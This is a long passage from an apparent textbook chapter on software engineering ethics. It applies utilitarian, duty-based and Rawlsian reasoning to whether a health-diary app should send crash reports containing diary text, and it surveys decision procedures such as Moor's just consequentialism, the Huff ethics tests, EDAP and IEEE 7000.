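| To keep others out | Only developers fixing faults can read a report, and the server deletes it after 90 days | Try to open one from another account, and look for one that is 91 days old |
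| To help if it goes wrong | The company tells everyone affected within three days of finding diary text on its server | Rehearse with an invented leak |
| To keep its word | The store description matches what the app sends | Compare the two before each release |

Under option C, users agree to send reports without diary text. If the app fails to remove a diary sentence, it sends that sentence without consent, even though the user tapped yes.

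Tests can't show that crash reports never contain diary text, but they can put an upper bound on how often they do. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if the team forces 30,000 crashes and finds no diary text in the reports, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one report in 10,000 contains any, provided the test crashes resemble real ones. If the app sends 200,000 reports a year, that bound still allows up to about 20 with diary text, and lowering it to one would take 600,000 test crashes without a failure. The team can automate these tests, so it has little excuse for stopping at 30,000.

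Some duties can't be written as software requirements. If the people in Baase's database would never have agreed to it, encrypting the file doesn't fix that. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to develop a tool at all as a question of business ethics that developers can't settle. A team can still report that none of the options passed the duty-based analysis.

### Whether the law already forbids it

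Option A may be illegal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from processing health data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and the obvious one here is the person's explicit consent. HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, mostly binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover a diary that people download for themselves, although other federal and state rules may.

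The same default could therefore be unlawful in Lyon and much harder to challenge in Ohio. Yet the company has treated both users the same way, so if it wronged one, it wronged the other. A company can also satisfy its lawyers with a consent clause that hardly any user will have read. The team has to ask both whether a design is lawful and whether it wrongs users, since a careful duty analysis is no defence in court.

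### Choosing the words of the maxim

A team can often get the verdict it wants by choosing how to word the rule. Option A could be described as "send crash reports so that we can fix faults", which sounds harmless, or as "copy people's private notes without telling them", which sounds like theft. A team could also add details until the rule fits nobody else. Everyone could act on "when a health diary with exactly one million users crashes, send its contents", because the rule would hardly ever apply.

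The defence is that a maxim is the rule the team is actually acting on, so it should include only details that affect the decision. The team can check by imagining each detail changed. It would still choose A with two million users, so the maxim should leave out the number of users. If the team would ask permission except that it expects to lose reports by asking, then not asking is part of the plan, and "without asking" has to stay in the maxim. This check relies on the team being honest with itself, and people outside the team are better placed to do it.

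*Ethics and Information Technology* recommends testing a principle on other cases and then revising it. Johnson tests the principle that nobody should ever intentionally end a human life against war and capital punishment. A person may then add an exception for self-defence, or keep the principle and change their mind about the cases. The diary team could test "no data leaves the phone without consent" in the same way. Even checking for an update reveals the phone's network address, so the rule as written would block security fixes. Narrowing the rule to diary text solves that, but the team must then decide whether text typed into the diary's search box counts as diary text, which it probably should.

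Some harmless maxims fail the test however honestly people state them. Suppose an IT manager waits a week before installing any update so that other companies find the bugs first. If everyone waited a week, nobody would find the bugs and the wait would be pointless. By the universal-law test this looks as bad as lying, yet few people would blame the manager, since the companies that install first usually do so by choice. This is a reason to use the second step mainly for raising suspicions, and to give more weight to the question about agreement. The engineering standard IEEE 7000 nonetheless includes the maxim question.

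### When duties conflict

*Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) describes the obligations that computing professionals have to clients, employers, other professionals and the public. In McFarland's teaching case, Deborah wants to falsify test data about a system for the government. Suppose a colleague who has signed a confidentiality agreement finds out. Her duty to keep her employer's business confidential conflicts with her duty to tell the truth about the system to the people who will depend on it.

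Strict deontologists have a partial answer. Duties that only forbid things can't conflict, because a person who does nothing breaks none of them. So the colleague can always refuse to sign the false report. But this doesn't settle whether she should warn anybody, because a duty to warn requires action.

Ross would have her weigh the two duties in the case at hand, but she should first check how far each one extends. An agreement to protect trade secrets is hardly a promise to help deceive a customer. She can also look for an action that breaches neither duty, such as taking the real data to Deborah's manager. If that fails and the flaws could injure someone, Ross's view favors telling the government, because he considers the duty not to injure especially strict.

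Ross also thought that people who rightly break a promise still owe something to the person they made it to. The colleague could respect that by disclosing the test results and nothing else about the company.

She may also be unsure how serious the flaws are. McFarland suggests comparing a hard case with a known one, here another release of a safety-critical system with a known and potentially dangerous flaw. He warns against accepting the comparison uncritically and asks whether software bugs are really that predictable and controllable.

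### Duties and small risks

A strict rule against injuring people seems to forbid most useful software. Suppose a hospital's dose calculator has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a death. Consequentialists can justify the calculator by the lives it saves. Strict deontologists don't weigh the duty against benefits, so they appear to have to ban it. The same reasoning seems to rule out satellite navigation and probably email.

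One possible solution is to apply the duty only above some level of risk, such as one in 1,000. But a company could then get around the rule by splitting its work into smaller updates. Ten updates that each add a risk of one in 2,000 would all be permissible, although together they create a risk of about one in 200.

Treating the duty as one of taking proper care is more promising. Under the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, a joint code of two computing societies, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe. George Washington University's *Software Reliability* (2006), a set of lecture slides, shortens this to being sure that it is safe. No engineer could be sure of that, but an engineer can have good grounds for believing that software is safe, even if the belief turns out to be false.

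People often assign blame according to how much care a company took. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In 2017 state-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in the products of a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group, and it spread around the world. Musser (2025) writes that CrowdStrike attracted far more criticism than Linkos. CrowdStrike's update appears to have been rushed and untested, while Linkos almost certainly couldn't have prevented the attack.

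The University of Washington's *How Good Is Good Enough?*, another set of teaching notes, measures care by standard practice. If a building that met the usual specifications falls in a magnitude 9.8 earthquake, we don't blame the engineers, but we do blame them if they ignored the specifications and the building falls in a small earthquake. This test works as long as standard practice is good. According to the notes, standard practice reflects the best practices known, but that is optimistic about software, and a whole industry can be careless.

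Other approaches focus on consent. Calvin University's *Risk and responsibility in software errors* has students ask who bears a risk, whether anyone consulted those people, and whether they were free to refuse. In *Software informed consent*, Miller (1998) notes that developers can't deliver perfect software but can predict its reliability statistically. He suggests that they explain the risk to buyers and let them decide, roughly as doctors do with patients.

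The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows what considering duties and rights adds. It gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, partly because its makers had removed the hardware safety locks and relied on software. Huff and colleagues consider whether hospitals should have kept using it while investigators looked for the cause. If no comparable treatment existed, continued use might well have produced the best total outcome. But patients had a right to know about the overdoses and to decline treatment, and a hospital that kept quiet would have wronged even the patients the machine cured.

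Consent has two weaknesses here. The buyer often isn't the person at risk, as when a hospital buys a machine and its patients bear the risk. People also can't consent to a risk that nobody can describe. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on the software-research blog Shape of Code, still calls estimating the likelihood that software will work as intended one of the field's big problems. For users to see a fault, a developer has to make a coding mistake, a user has to supply input that triggers it, and the effect has to spread far enough to become visible. The last two conditions depend on how people use the software, which the developer may not know before release.

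### What people would accept without knowing their place

The contract approach extends the idea of consent to people whom nobody can ask. The philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that keeps them from knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that he thought they would choose equal basic rights for everyone, then fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of income and wealth.

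In *Paramedic Ethics for Computer Professionals* (1992), W. Robert Collins and Keith Miller presented an ethics method for computer professionals in a hurry. They compared it to a paramedic's work and said that it didn't replace analysis by professional ethicists. In *How Good Is Good Enough?* (1994), they joined Bethany Spielman and Phillip Wherry to apply Rawls to the question of when software is ready for release. The paper starts from the fact that errors are inevitable, since people can misuse even a program that matches perfect specifications. A provider therefore has to decide when to release the software and how to protect people from the errors that remain. One of the paper's examples is the nine-hour failure of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in January 1990.

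The parties to their contract include providers, who may be a manufacturer or a single programmer, and users, who may be a secretary with a word processor or a pilot in a computer-controlled aircraft. They also include the "penumbra", meaning people whom the software affects although they neither make nor use it. The parties don't know which of these they will be. The rules they would agree on come down to three:

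- Don't increase harm to the people who are already worst off.
- Don't add risk where the surroundings are already dangerous.
- Make hard trade-offs between cost and safety as if the public will find out about them.

On this account, the acceptable failure rate depends on what the software is used for. Writers can tolerate a word processor that crashes once a month, but nobody who might turn out to be a passenger would accept the same rate in cockpit software.

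Designers can easily forget the penumbra, the people a system affects who don't build, buy or use it. *Reducing Software Failures* blames many failures on teams that considered only the developer and the customer. It mentions the Aegis radar system, whose messages weren't clear to crews in a hostile environment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an airliner. The passengers, who had the most to lose from the display, had no part in specifying it.

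The approach also helps with release dates. An update might close a security hole but lock blind customers out of an app for two weeks. People who didn't know whether they were blind would want to know what the app was for, because they might accept two weeks without a photo editor but probably not without a banking app. Many would ask why the company couldn't leave the old version running for screen-reader users who preferred to take the risk.

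In the crash-report case, a party might turn out to be a developer, a user with a dull diary, the sister, or someone hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner. Rawls thought that people choosing under such ignorance would protect the worst position they might end up in. The worst position under A is having your secrets published. The worst under C is losing entries to a fault that fuller reports would have helped to fix, which is much less bad, so the parties would choose C.

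The economist John Harsanyi argued, against Rawls, that such people should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick whatever gives the best average. On the team's figures, A nets about 20 minutes per user in the first year and C about 17, so people reasoning his way would choose A, and the contract approach becomes utilitarianism again. Rawls replied that the parties have no basis for assigning those probabilities and shouldn't gamble with the things that matter most. His reply seems stronger for the person hiding a pregnancy than for a choice between two word processors.

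Rawls's theory also may not apply to products at all. According to *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, legal scholars almost universally held that private dealings such as contracts lie outside his two principles, which he designed for a society's main institutions. But Brey (1998) argues that technologies can work like social structures, giving people opportunities and constraints, and that when they do, we should judge them as we judge other social structures. That is convincing for a phone network or a dominant operating system, but less so for a diary app with many competitors. Even so, a team can use the veil of ignorance as a way of thinking without claiming that its app is a basic institution.

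*Exploration of a Contractarian Procedure for Participatory Design* (Chapman, 2006) describes a trial of the veil of ignorance with real users. Chapman, a researcher at Microsoft, gathered six adults who had already used an early version of a product he couldn't name. After introducing them to Kant, he had them imagine being stranded on an island with one job too few. He had already assigned the jobs by lot and kept the assignments secret. In two groups of three, the participants had to divide up a weekly income and houses that ranged from luxurious to terrible.

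One group gave the best houses to the people whose work needed the space and the highest income to the person without a job. The other drew lots for the houses and paid all the workers equally and the unemployed person less. Chapman found both schemes broadly compatible with Rawls, though the second is compatible only if rewarding work benefits everybody.

The next day he asked them to do the same for the product, whose owners could use it in ways that might worry other people, much as bloggers can upset the people they write about. The groups suggested particular controls and material to teach users etiquette, but produced no general principles.

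One trial with six people can't show whether the method works for products. The result may have come out as it did because all six had already used the product and so knew which side of the conflict they were on, while nobody in the island exercise knew which job they would get. A diary team could assign roles by lot, including the sister's, and keep them sealed until the group had agreed on a rule.

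## Combining the two analyses

The diary team has two conflicting results. Sending crash reports by default (A) ranks highest on hours, with 340,000 a year, compared with 290,000 for stripping the text and asking once (C) and 238,000 for opt-in (B). But A is the only option that takes users' private notes without asking.

The two kinds of analysis often agree, and then nobody needs a rule for combining them. Loui and Miller give three reasons against sending spam. The first is about consequences, because spam wastes people's time and makes them trust email less. Spam also breaks the Golden Rule, because spammers don't want to receive it themselves. It fails Kant's test too, because if everybody sent it, the networks would clog and nobody could communicate. A company planning a mass mailing would get the same answer from each. Option A is harder because the two analyses disagree, and philosophers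 have several rules for such cases.

### Duties first, then the best of what is left

The simplest rule treats duties as side constraints. The team removes every option that breaches a duty, then picks the remaining option with the highest total. This rules out A and leaves C with the highest total, 290,000 hours. Choosing C over A gives up 50,000 hours in the first year, or three minutes per user.

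Engineers look for the cheapest bridge only among designs that can carry the load. Software teams can likewise rule out designs that violate a duty before comparing the benefits of the rest. This order stops a team from using tiny gains for many people to justify a wrong done to a few.

It also makes the least reliable estimate in the team's table irrelevant. Once A is ruled out, C beats B even if leaks never happen, so the team doesn't have to decide whether an exposed diary is worth 20 hours or 200.

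The objection is that the rule applies however large the loss. If nobody had thought of C, the team would have had to choose B and give up 102,000 hours, and it would have had to choose B even if the loss had been 100 million hours. The rule also fails when every option breaches a duty. If an update closes a security hole but locks blind customers out, the company wrongs somebody whether it ships or waits, so the rule removes both options.

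### Moor's version for computing

In *Just consequentialism and computing*, Moor (1999) adapted this rule to computer ethics. He complained that applied ethicists were choosing their answers from an "inconsistent pile of principles", and he wanted one theory that used both duties and outcomes. He judges policies, which can be anything from a law to an informal habit. A policy must first pass a test of impartiality. People then compare the consequences of the policies that pass, and they can choose any good one, even if it isn't the best.

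The test comes from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The first step is to describe the policy in general terms. The second is to ask whether a rational person who didn't know who would gain or lose would let everyone follow it. A company that secretly puts defective chips in its products is following a policy of deceptively selling things that may seriously hurt people. Nobody would accept that, because others could then do it to them. A burglar alarm that calls the police harms the burglar, but most of us could accept a general policy of letting people harm, within limits, those who are unjustly harming them.

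Moor allows exceptions to duties, which partly answers the complaint that keeping them can do too much harm. Suppose an airline lets software fly its planes and then finds a dangerous bug. Grounding the planes harms passengers who had counted on flying, but any impartial person would allow it, and the airline can make the exception public.

Moor's closest case to the diary app is a real one from 1990, when the software company Lotus planned to sell a database with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans. Lotus dropped the plan after a public outcry. A conventional consequentialist would point to the harm the product might do, such as people losing jobs or insurance. Moor adds that even if none of this happened, allowing the sale would let anyone else put people at similar risk whenever the benefits looked large. He thinks no rational, impartial person would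 accept that. Option A follows a similar policy, in which companies may copy private text without asking when it helps them improve a product.

However, Gert lets impartial people weigh harms and benefits differently. They will all judge some policies unjust and others just, but they will disagree about the rest. Moor clearly excludes only the policies they would all call unjust. So if one sensible person who cares little about privacy and is tired of losing diary entries would accept A, then A passes the test and wins on hours.

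Moor may also assume agreement that doesn't exist. He argues that no impartial person would allow someone to illegally copy a word processor for a graduate student too poor to buy it, since others could then break laws to help their friends. Plenty of people would accept a narrower exception for students who could never have bought the program. The diary team would probably do better to ask whether the people with the most to lose could accept A.

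### Duties that give way in an emergency

Huff and colleagues retell a dilemma by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Terrorists are about to shoot 20 villagers, but offer to let 19 go if a visitor shoots the other one. A strict deontologist would refuse, but many people who would refuse to kill one person to save 19 would start to doubt themselves if they could save 20,000.

Threshold deontologists hold that we must keep our duties until doing so would cause enough harm, and that past this threshold we should decide by outcomes. Suppose an update made the diary's medicine list show the wrong doses, and the developers could find the fault only by reading the entries that triggered it. On the threshold view, the company might be allowed to copy those entries without asking. Three minutes of each user's time is far too small a harm to reach the threshold, so the team should choose C.

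Software teams will rarely need this exception, since an app can usually ask permission in a few seconds, even in an emergency. Security researchers, who may have to decide whether to enter a criminal's server to protect the victims, need it more often.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, though, and setting it as a total has odd results. If the team sets it at a million hours a year, the diary app's 50,000 hours fall far short, so A is wrong. If the app had 100 million users, the gap between A and C would grow to about 2 million hours, which is past the threshold, so A would be right. Yet each user would lose only a little over a minute by the switch to C, because the work of building the text-stripping tool doesn't grow with the number of users. The duty to ask would therefore be weakest for the company with the most diaries.

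A team can avoid this by basing the threshold on what the worst-placed person stands to lose, rather than on the total loss. At some point, one more minute of harm will still turn a forbidden act into a permitted one, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary. Defenders can reply that laws often set cutoffs like this, such as speed limits and voting ages.

### Weighing one duty against another

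For Ross, doing good is itself a duty, so the team weighs the hours against the duty not to take people's notes, even when there is no emergency. It then judges which duty is stronger in this case.

Ross offered no formula for that judgment, but the team can use its figures to narrow it. A leak under A would expose 300,000 people, so the company would hold notes from roughly that many. The 50,000 hours come to ten minutes per person. The team should therefore choose A only if taking someone's private notes without asking is less bad than depriving that person of ten minutes. The team should leave the harm from leaks out of this comparison because it has already subtracted that harm from A's total.

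Most people would probably say it's worse than losing ten minutes, which again favors C. If the gap in hours were fifty times bigger, each person would lose more than eight hours, and people would disagree more. So this way of deciding depends on the size of the gap, unlike a side constraint.

A strict deontologist will say that even asking the question about ten minutes is a mistake, because reading someone's diary differs in kind from making them wait for a bus, and weighing the two together turns the duty into one more thing to trade off. A more practical worry is that two honest teams can weigh the same duties and disagree, and a dishonest team can decide first and do the weighing afterwards.

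### Acting on how sure you are

A team may not know which moral theory is right, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. The debate is centuries old and unsettled, but the diary team has to decide before it ships in the spring. One response is to give each theory a probability, as a doctor might with uncertain diagnoses, and choose the option with the best expected value.

Suppose the team is 80% confident in the utilitarian view and 20% confident in the duty view. A's lead of 50,000 hours counts only if the utilitarian view is right, so its expected value is 0.8 × 50,000 = 40,000 hours. The breach counts only if the duty view is right. If V is the badness of the breach in hours, C is the better choice when 0.2 × V is more than 40,000. That requires V to be more than 200,000 hours, or about 40 minutes for each of the 300,000 people.

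This approach is attractive because an unlikely theory still counts if it treats the stakes as very high. A team that only followed the theory it found most likely would choose A here, and would still choose it if the breach were extremely serious.

There is no agreed way to set V. Utilitarians measure well-being, which the team has converted into hours, but strict deontologists don't measure a breach in hours, and nobody has found a scale that both sides accept. If the duty is absolute, V is infinite, and the team would have to obey the duty even if it saw only a one-in-a-million chance that the duty exists. The theory that assigns the most extreme values would then determine every decision.

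One proposed fix assumes that each theory has the same amount at stake. The breach would then be as bad on the duty view as choosing the worst option over the best is on the utilitarian view. In the team's table, the best total is A's 340,000 hours and the worst is 0, for sending no reports. That makes V 340,000, which is more than 200,000, so C is the better choice.

Suppose someone removes "no crash reports" from the list because nobody wanted it. B is then the worst option, and the gap between A and B is 102,000 hours, so V falls to 102,000 and A wins. But removing an unwanted option shouldn't change whether the company has to ask before copying a diary.

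The 20% figure is no more reliable than V. A team can use the calculation to see how much it would have to trust the duty-based view before changing its mind, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as the answer.

### Designing a way out

C exists only because somebody on the team thought of removing the text before it left the phone. Whitbeck (2011) argues in *Ethics as Design* that people facing a moral problem have to come up with possible responses as well as evaluate them. She therefore compares moral problems with design problems, which also come without a list of answers.

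van Amerongen (2004), in *The Moral Designer*, reviews an earlier book of hers and describes one of its examples. A city has money to improve one of two road junctions. One, in the countryside, has a few fatal accidents, and the other, in town, has many minor ones. A philosopher will tend to ask which matters more. Whitbeck asks whether cheaper signs could go up at both. She also wants to know why the accidents happen, because if drunk drivers cause most of those in town, changing the junction will hardly help. And she advises working on several solutions at once in case one of them fails. The diary team could follow that advice by preparing B's opt-in screen while it tests whether C's text-stripping works.

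Moving from A to B loses 102,000 hours, and C recovers 52,000 of them in the first year. After that the team no longer spends time building the tool, so C recovers 82,000 a year.

Huff and colleagues suggest finding such options by imagining the perfect solution, then changing it as little as possible until it becomes feasible. For the diary, the perfect solution would let developers learn everything about each crash without any private word leaving the phone. Removing the text automatically is about as close as the team can get.

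They also set out what to do when no such solution turns up, using the example of a student on a work placement at a factory. She finds that workers are skipping the safety procedures for a catalyst that causes cancer. There's a safer catalyst, but it costs more, and her boss tells her to drop the subject. Their advice runs in this order:

1. Gather more information. Why do the workers skip the procedures, and do they know about the cancer risk?
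2. Look for a design that satisfies both values, such as a control system that lets workers run the process from a safe distance.
3. Failing that, compromise. The company could warn the workers, shorten the procedures and relax its production targets.
4. Failing that, put the more important value first. Here that is safety, so the company should buy the safer catalyst.
5. If the boss still refuses, object, first inside the company and then outside it.
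6. As a last resort, leave.

In this scheme, giving up one value for another comes only fourth. That seems right for software, where changing a design is usually cheaper than in a factory.

A team could also consider having the diary app strip the text and then send reports without asking, so that it still gets reports from people who would have tapped "no". Whether that wrongs anybody depends on what is left in the report and how often the stripping fails. This option would beat A on hours in the first year only if refusals accounted for more than 50,000 hours of the 80,000-hour gap between A's savings and C's.

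van Amerongen objects that redesign goes around a moral question without answering it. With cheap signs at both junctions, the city still doesn't know how many minor accidents are as bad as one death. This is true, and the diary team hasn't escaped either. C is still 50,000 hours behind A, so the team still needs some rule for choosing between them. But it's now arguing about three minutes per user instead of the six that B would cost, and more people will agree about three.

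Redesign also takes time. Building C requires 30,000 hours, so a team that discovers the problem a week before release may have only A and B to choose from.

### Collins and Miller's paramedic method

Few engineers will work through these rules from scratch, and several people have written procedures for applying them. Collins and Miller tried theirs on two realistic dilemmas, reasoning as the people in each case might.

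*Analyzing Therac-25*, an exercise on the teaching site ComputingCases.org, uses a modified version on the radiotherapy machine that overdosed its patients. It has four phases:

1. **Gather data.** List the stakeholders. Then draw them with arrows between them for the duties each owes and the rights each has.
2. **Analyse the data.** Note each stakeholder's opportunities and vulnerabilities, which is the utilitarian part. Then note how far each duty was kept, and who violated or protected each right.
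3. **Construct an alternative.** Pick an important actor and describe something better that it could have done.
4. **Judge the alternative.** Go back over everyone's opportunities, vulnerabilities, duties and rights. Imagine the stakeholders negotiating over whether to adopt it, then rank it against the others.

The drawing makes gaps visible. On the diary team's drawing, an arrow for privacy would run from the company to the sister, but no arrow would run back because she never agreed to anything. The exercise includes a warning that the obvious list of groups in the Therac-25 case leaves out the patients.

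Students can hold the negotiation behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but the method has no rule for ranking the alternatives at the end. The only guidance is that an alternative can be better than the others without being perfect. So if the negotiators for the company and the sister never agree, the person running the analysis has to decide.

*Ethical Decisions*, a set of teaching notes, calls the paramedic method algorithmic. That label fits the first two phases better than the last. Miller himself, writing with Loui, warned that no step-by-step method gives a mechanical answer to a hard ethical question.

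### Quick tests

The textbook by Huff, Frey and Cruz-Cruz takes less time to apply. The engineer names one person or group who has to act, the action, the stakeholders and the likely consequences, and then runs four tests:

- **Harm:** does the action do more good and less harm than the alternatives?
- **Reversibility:** would I think this a good choice if I were one of the people affected?
- **Publicity:** would I want people to judge my character by it?
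- **Code of ethics:** does it fit my profession's standards?

*Ethics Tests For Solution Evaluation* (2015) matches the first three tests with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. A fifth test, feasibility, covers time, money, law and technical limits.

For the diary app, option A does badly on the reversibility and publicity tests. The sister would be unlikely to call it a good choice, and a headline about an app that copied people's diaries would embarrass everyone involved. Option C passes both tests fairly easily.

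The reversibility test depends on imagination, and A may not bother an engineer who has never kept a diary. Huff and colleagues raise the same difficulty with someone choosing computers for schoolteachers. A person comfortable with computers will find it hard to judge what they are like for somebody who finds them frightening, so it would be safer to ask a few teachers.

Small changes in the wording of the harm test can change the answer. At one point, Huff and colleagues have students choose the option with the best ratio of benefit to harm. A saves 400,000 hours and loses 60,000, a ratio of about 7. C's ratio is about 11, counting the hours spent building it as a harm, and B's is about 21. This is the exact reverse of the ranking by totals, because a ratio favors small, safe options.

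*Applying the Ethics Tests to Alternative Actions* requires an option to do less harm and more good than the others, and none of the diary team's options does both. *Ethics Tests* (2019), on an open-textbook site, leaves out the good and selects the option that does the least harm. On the team's figures, that option is to send no crash reports, and the same reasoning would favor not building the app. Engineers should instead compare the total good and harm of each option.

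Huff and colleagues know that totals can hide unfairness, and they suggest counting an unfair harm twice, once as a harm and once as an injustice. Counting hours lost to leaks twice would put C ahead of A, since C leads once each of those hours counts for more than 1.83 other hours. Doubling is crude, but it forces someone to ask who is harmed for the sake of the benefits.

When the tests disagree, Huff and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign of a weakness in the design. They advise the engineer to change the design or combine it with another, rather than drop the inconvenient test. *How can these ethics tests be used?* gives the example of a supervisor who orders an employee to dump a drum of toxic chemicals behind the plant. The employee can use the tests both to judge the order and to develop a better proposal, such as a manufacturing process that doesn't produce the chemicals.

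### Ethical deliberation inside a development team

Jan Gogoll, Niina Zuber and colleagues set out a third procedure, Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes (EDAP), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*. They wrote it for agile teams, which build software in short rounds and settle many details along the way. It has three steps:

1. Find out which values are at stake for the company, its industry and society.
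2. Examine them. Would we want this feature in all similar situations? Do the benefits outweigh the costs, given what we don't know? What attitudes does the software encourage or undermine? And how does all this fit the way we want to live?
3. Work out a solution that the team can actually build.

One example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. Its purpose is to let them live independently for longer, so it needs a camera to notice when somebody falls. But people don't want the robot to film them naked or record where they keep their valuables. The developers can program it not to record certain scenes or, where doctors need a recording, to blur the picture or turn it into a cartoon.

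Gogoll and colleagues divide the ethical questions about a product among four levels, and the diary app's questions fit the same scheme:

| Level | Who decides | Nursing robot | Health diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Society | Should robots care for the elderly? | What may apps do with health notes? |
| Strategy | Company management | Should we build one, and how will it make money? | Should we run a diary, and who pays for it? |
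| Product concept | Project team | What should it be able to do? | Should it report crashes, and by default? |
| Development | Developers | How do we build each feature? | How does it strip the text, and what does the prompt say? |

The division of responsibility protects developers from blame for a business model they didn't choose. It also gives them a specific job, because few managers will know how a crash report works in enough detail to see the problem. If the project team ordered crash reports to be sent by default, the developers could still remove the diary text before sending. A developer who suspects that the people above them have missed something has a duty to check.

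However, questions aren't always decided at the level where they belong. When Google received requests to remove information about people from its search results, a software engineer flagged at least some of them as bugs and in effect made the final decision, without a last review by the lawyers. A default setting could be the responsibility of either the project team or the developers, so each group may assume that the other has thought about it.

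EDAP also has no rule for what to do when its questions lead to different answers. Gogoll and colleagues would say this is deliberate, because they don't think any single theory fits every technical decision, and they regard ethical deliberation as a skill learned by practice. The engineering standard IEEE 7000 likewise has teams consider questions from several theories together.

### Picking the theory that suits you

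A team with two theories could use whichever one justifies what it already wants to do. A manager who wants option A can cite the hours it would save. A week later, the same manager can avoid fixing a slow but profitable checkout page by arguing that no user has a right to speed.

Gogoll and colleagues make a similar complaint about codes of ethics, which list many values, such as privacy, transparency and safety, without ranking them. Engineers can nearly always find a value that supports their choice, and it is often the one that is easiest to satisfy. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion you already want. Teams may also wait until the product is finished and then look for values that fit it.

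The same complaint applies to EDAP, since it begins by collecting values, partly from those codes. A team that leaves privacy out in the first step won't examine it in the second. As a safeguard, the team must answer questions about universality, consequences and attitudes for every feature, so it can't stop after the one that most favors the feature. But it can still decide how much each answer counts.

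The paramedic method does somewhat better because its user has to speak for people with opposing interests. It works best when a different person speaks for each party, since one engineer imagining all of them may argue the sister's side rather weakly.

Huff and colleagues have two safeguards against picking whichever test gives a convenient answer. Engineers have to run all the tests and revise any design that fails one. They also have to analyse one agent at a time, because Huff and colleagues have noticed that people switch to discussing other people's motives when their own choice becomes uncomfortable. Engineers may still change their minds, but Huff and colleagues distinguish reasonable people, who do so for good reasons and after examining themselves, from "chameleons", who copy the prevailing opinion, and "opportunists", who follow their own interests, such as a manager who uses utilitarian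 reasoning only when it benefits them.

Moor's impartiality test also makes special pleading harder, because a company that claims an exception has to let its competitors claim it too. Treating duties as side constraints gives the strongest protection, since duties are always checked first and no total benefit can bring back an option that violates one. Someone still has to decide which duties are on the list, and a team could quietly leave one off.

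Choosing a procedure also leaves room for personal preference. *Ethical Decisions* points out that people's assumptions about ethics influence which method they use. In *The Ethical Decision-Making Process*, Barger (2012) asks whether his own eight-step procedure leads to better decisions or just helps people document their instincts. He thinks it probably does lead to better decisions, but admits that he can't prove it.

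A team can avoid picking a rule to fit the answer it wants by writing the rule down before anyone has worked out the totals. The diary team could have agreed in advance that duties come first, or that a breach of duty outweighs any benefit of less than an hour per person. If it chooses a rule only after seeing that A leads by 50,000 hours, those who want A can set their confidence in utilitarianism high enough, say 80%, to justify A. The team can also test the rule on an old decision that its members now regret. If they want a different rule for that decision, they should explain why before they apply either rule to the crash reports.

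## IEEE 7000 and the experiments behind it

Philosophers and computing teachers devised most of the procedures for combining moral theories, and engineers can choose whether to use them. Companies are more used to following standards. In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that publishes the Wi-Fi standards, published IEEE 7000, which sets out how to find ethical concerns while designing a system and turn them into requirements. In 2022 it also became the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

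More than 30 experts worked on the text over about five years. One of them, Sarah Spiekermann of Vienna University of Economics and Business, helped start the project, was the main author of the early drafts and served as vice-chair. She and her colleagues also developed Value-Based Engineering, a method for putting the standard into practice, and ran the experiments described below, so the method was tested largely by its designers.

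Teams that follow the standard go through five processes:

1. Describe the system, its uses and everyone it affects.
2. Find out which values it could serve or damage, and rank them.
3. Write requirements that protect those values.
4. Work out what could stop the system from meeting the requirements, and design against it.
5. Keep a record of these decisions and share it with the people affected.

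A company can claim to conform to IEEE 7000 without carrying out every prescribed activity if it achieves the outcomes in some other way, as Winkler (2023) explains in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, his doctoral thesis under Spiekermann. The standard also includes a disclaimer that following it can't guarantee an ethical system, because so much depends on the people who apply it.

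### How a value becomes a requirement

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) works through the method with a start-up that planned a telemedicine service. A general practitioner would give patients a first diagnosis by video, then refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly.

The analysis started with the system's boundaries. The company meant to use another firm's video software and to store health records with a cloud provider. If criminals broke into the provider's servers, patients would stop trusting the company even if it had been careful, so Spiekermann and Winkler want the analysis to include such partners. The list of 20 stakeholders included students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors without enough of a reputation to earn a good rating.

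The next step is value elicitation, which means finding out which human values a planned system could serve or damage. Teams ask three questions, one from each family of moral theory. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, word them roughly like this:

- Consequences: "what human, social, economic, or other values are affected, positively or negatively"?
- Character: what is the system's long-term impact on "the personal character of the affected stakeholders"?
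- Maxims: "what personal maxims or value priorities does the project team see affected"?

For the first two questions, the team must imagine the system in use at scale. The third covers only maxims that team members think important enough to preserve in society. If the place where the system will run has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it.

Spiekermann and Winkler use three theories because of a weakness they saw in Value Sensitive Design, an older approach that Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s. Its users can pick any ethical theory, and many just list benefits and harms, so they apply utilitarianism without having chosen it.

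Teams aren't supposed to start from a ready-made list of values such as privacy and transparency. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking the location of elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group had read such a list and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group hadn't read it but visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help from staff quickly and didn't much mind sharing their location in return. Since the second group both skipped the list and visited the shop, it is impossible to tell which made the difference.

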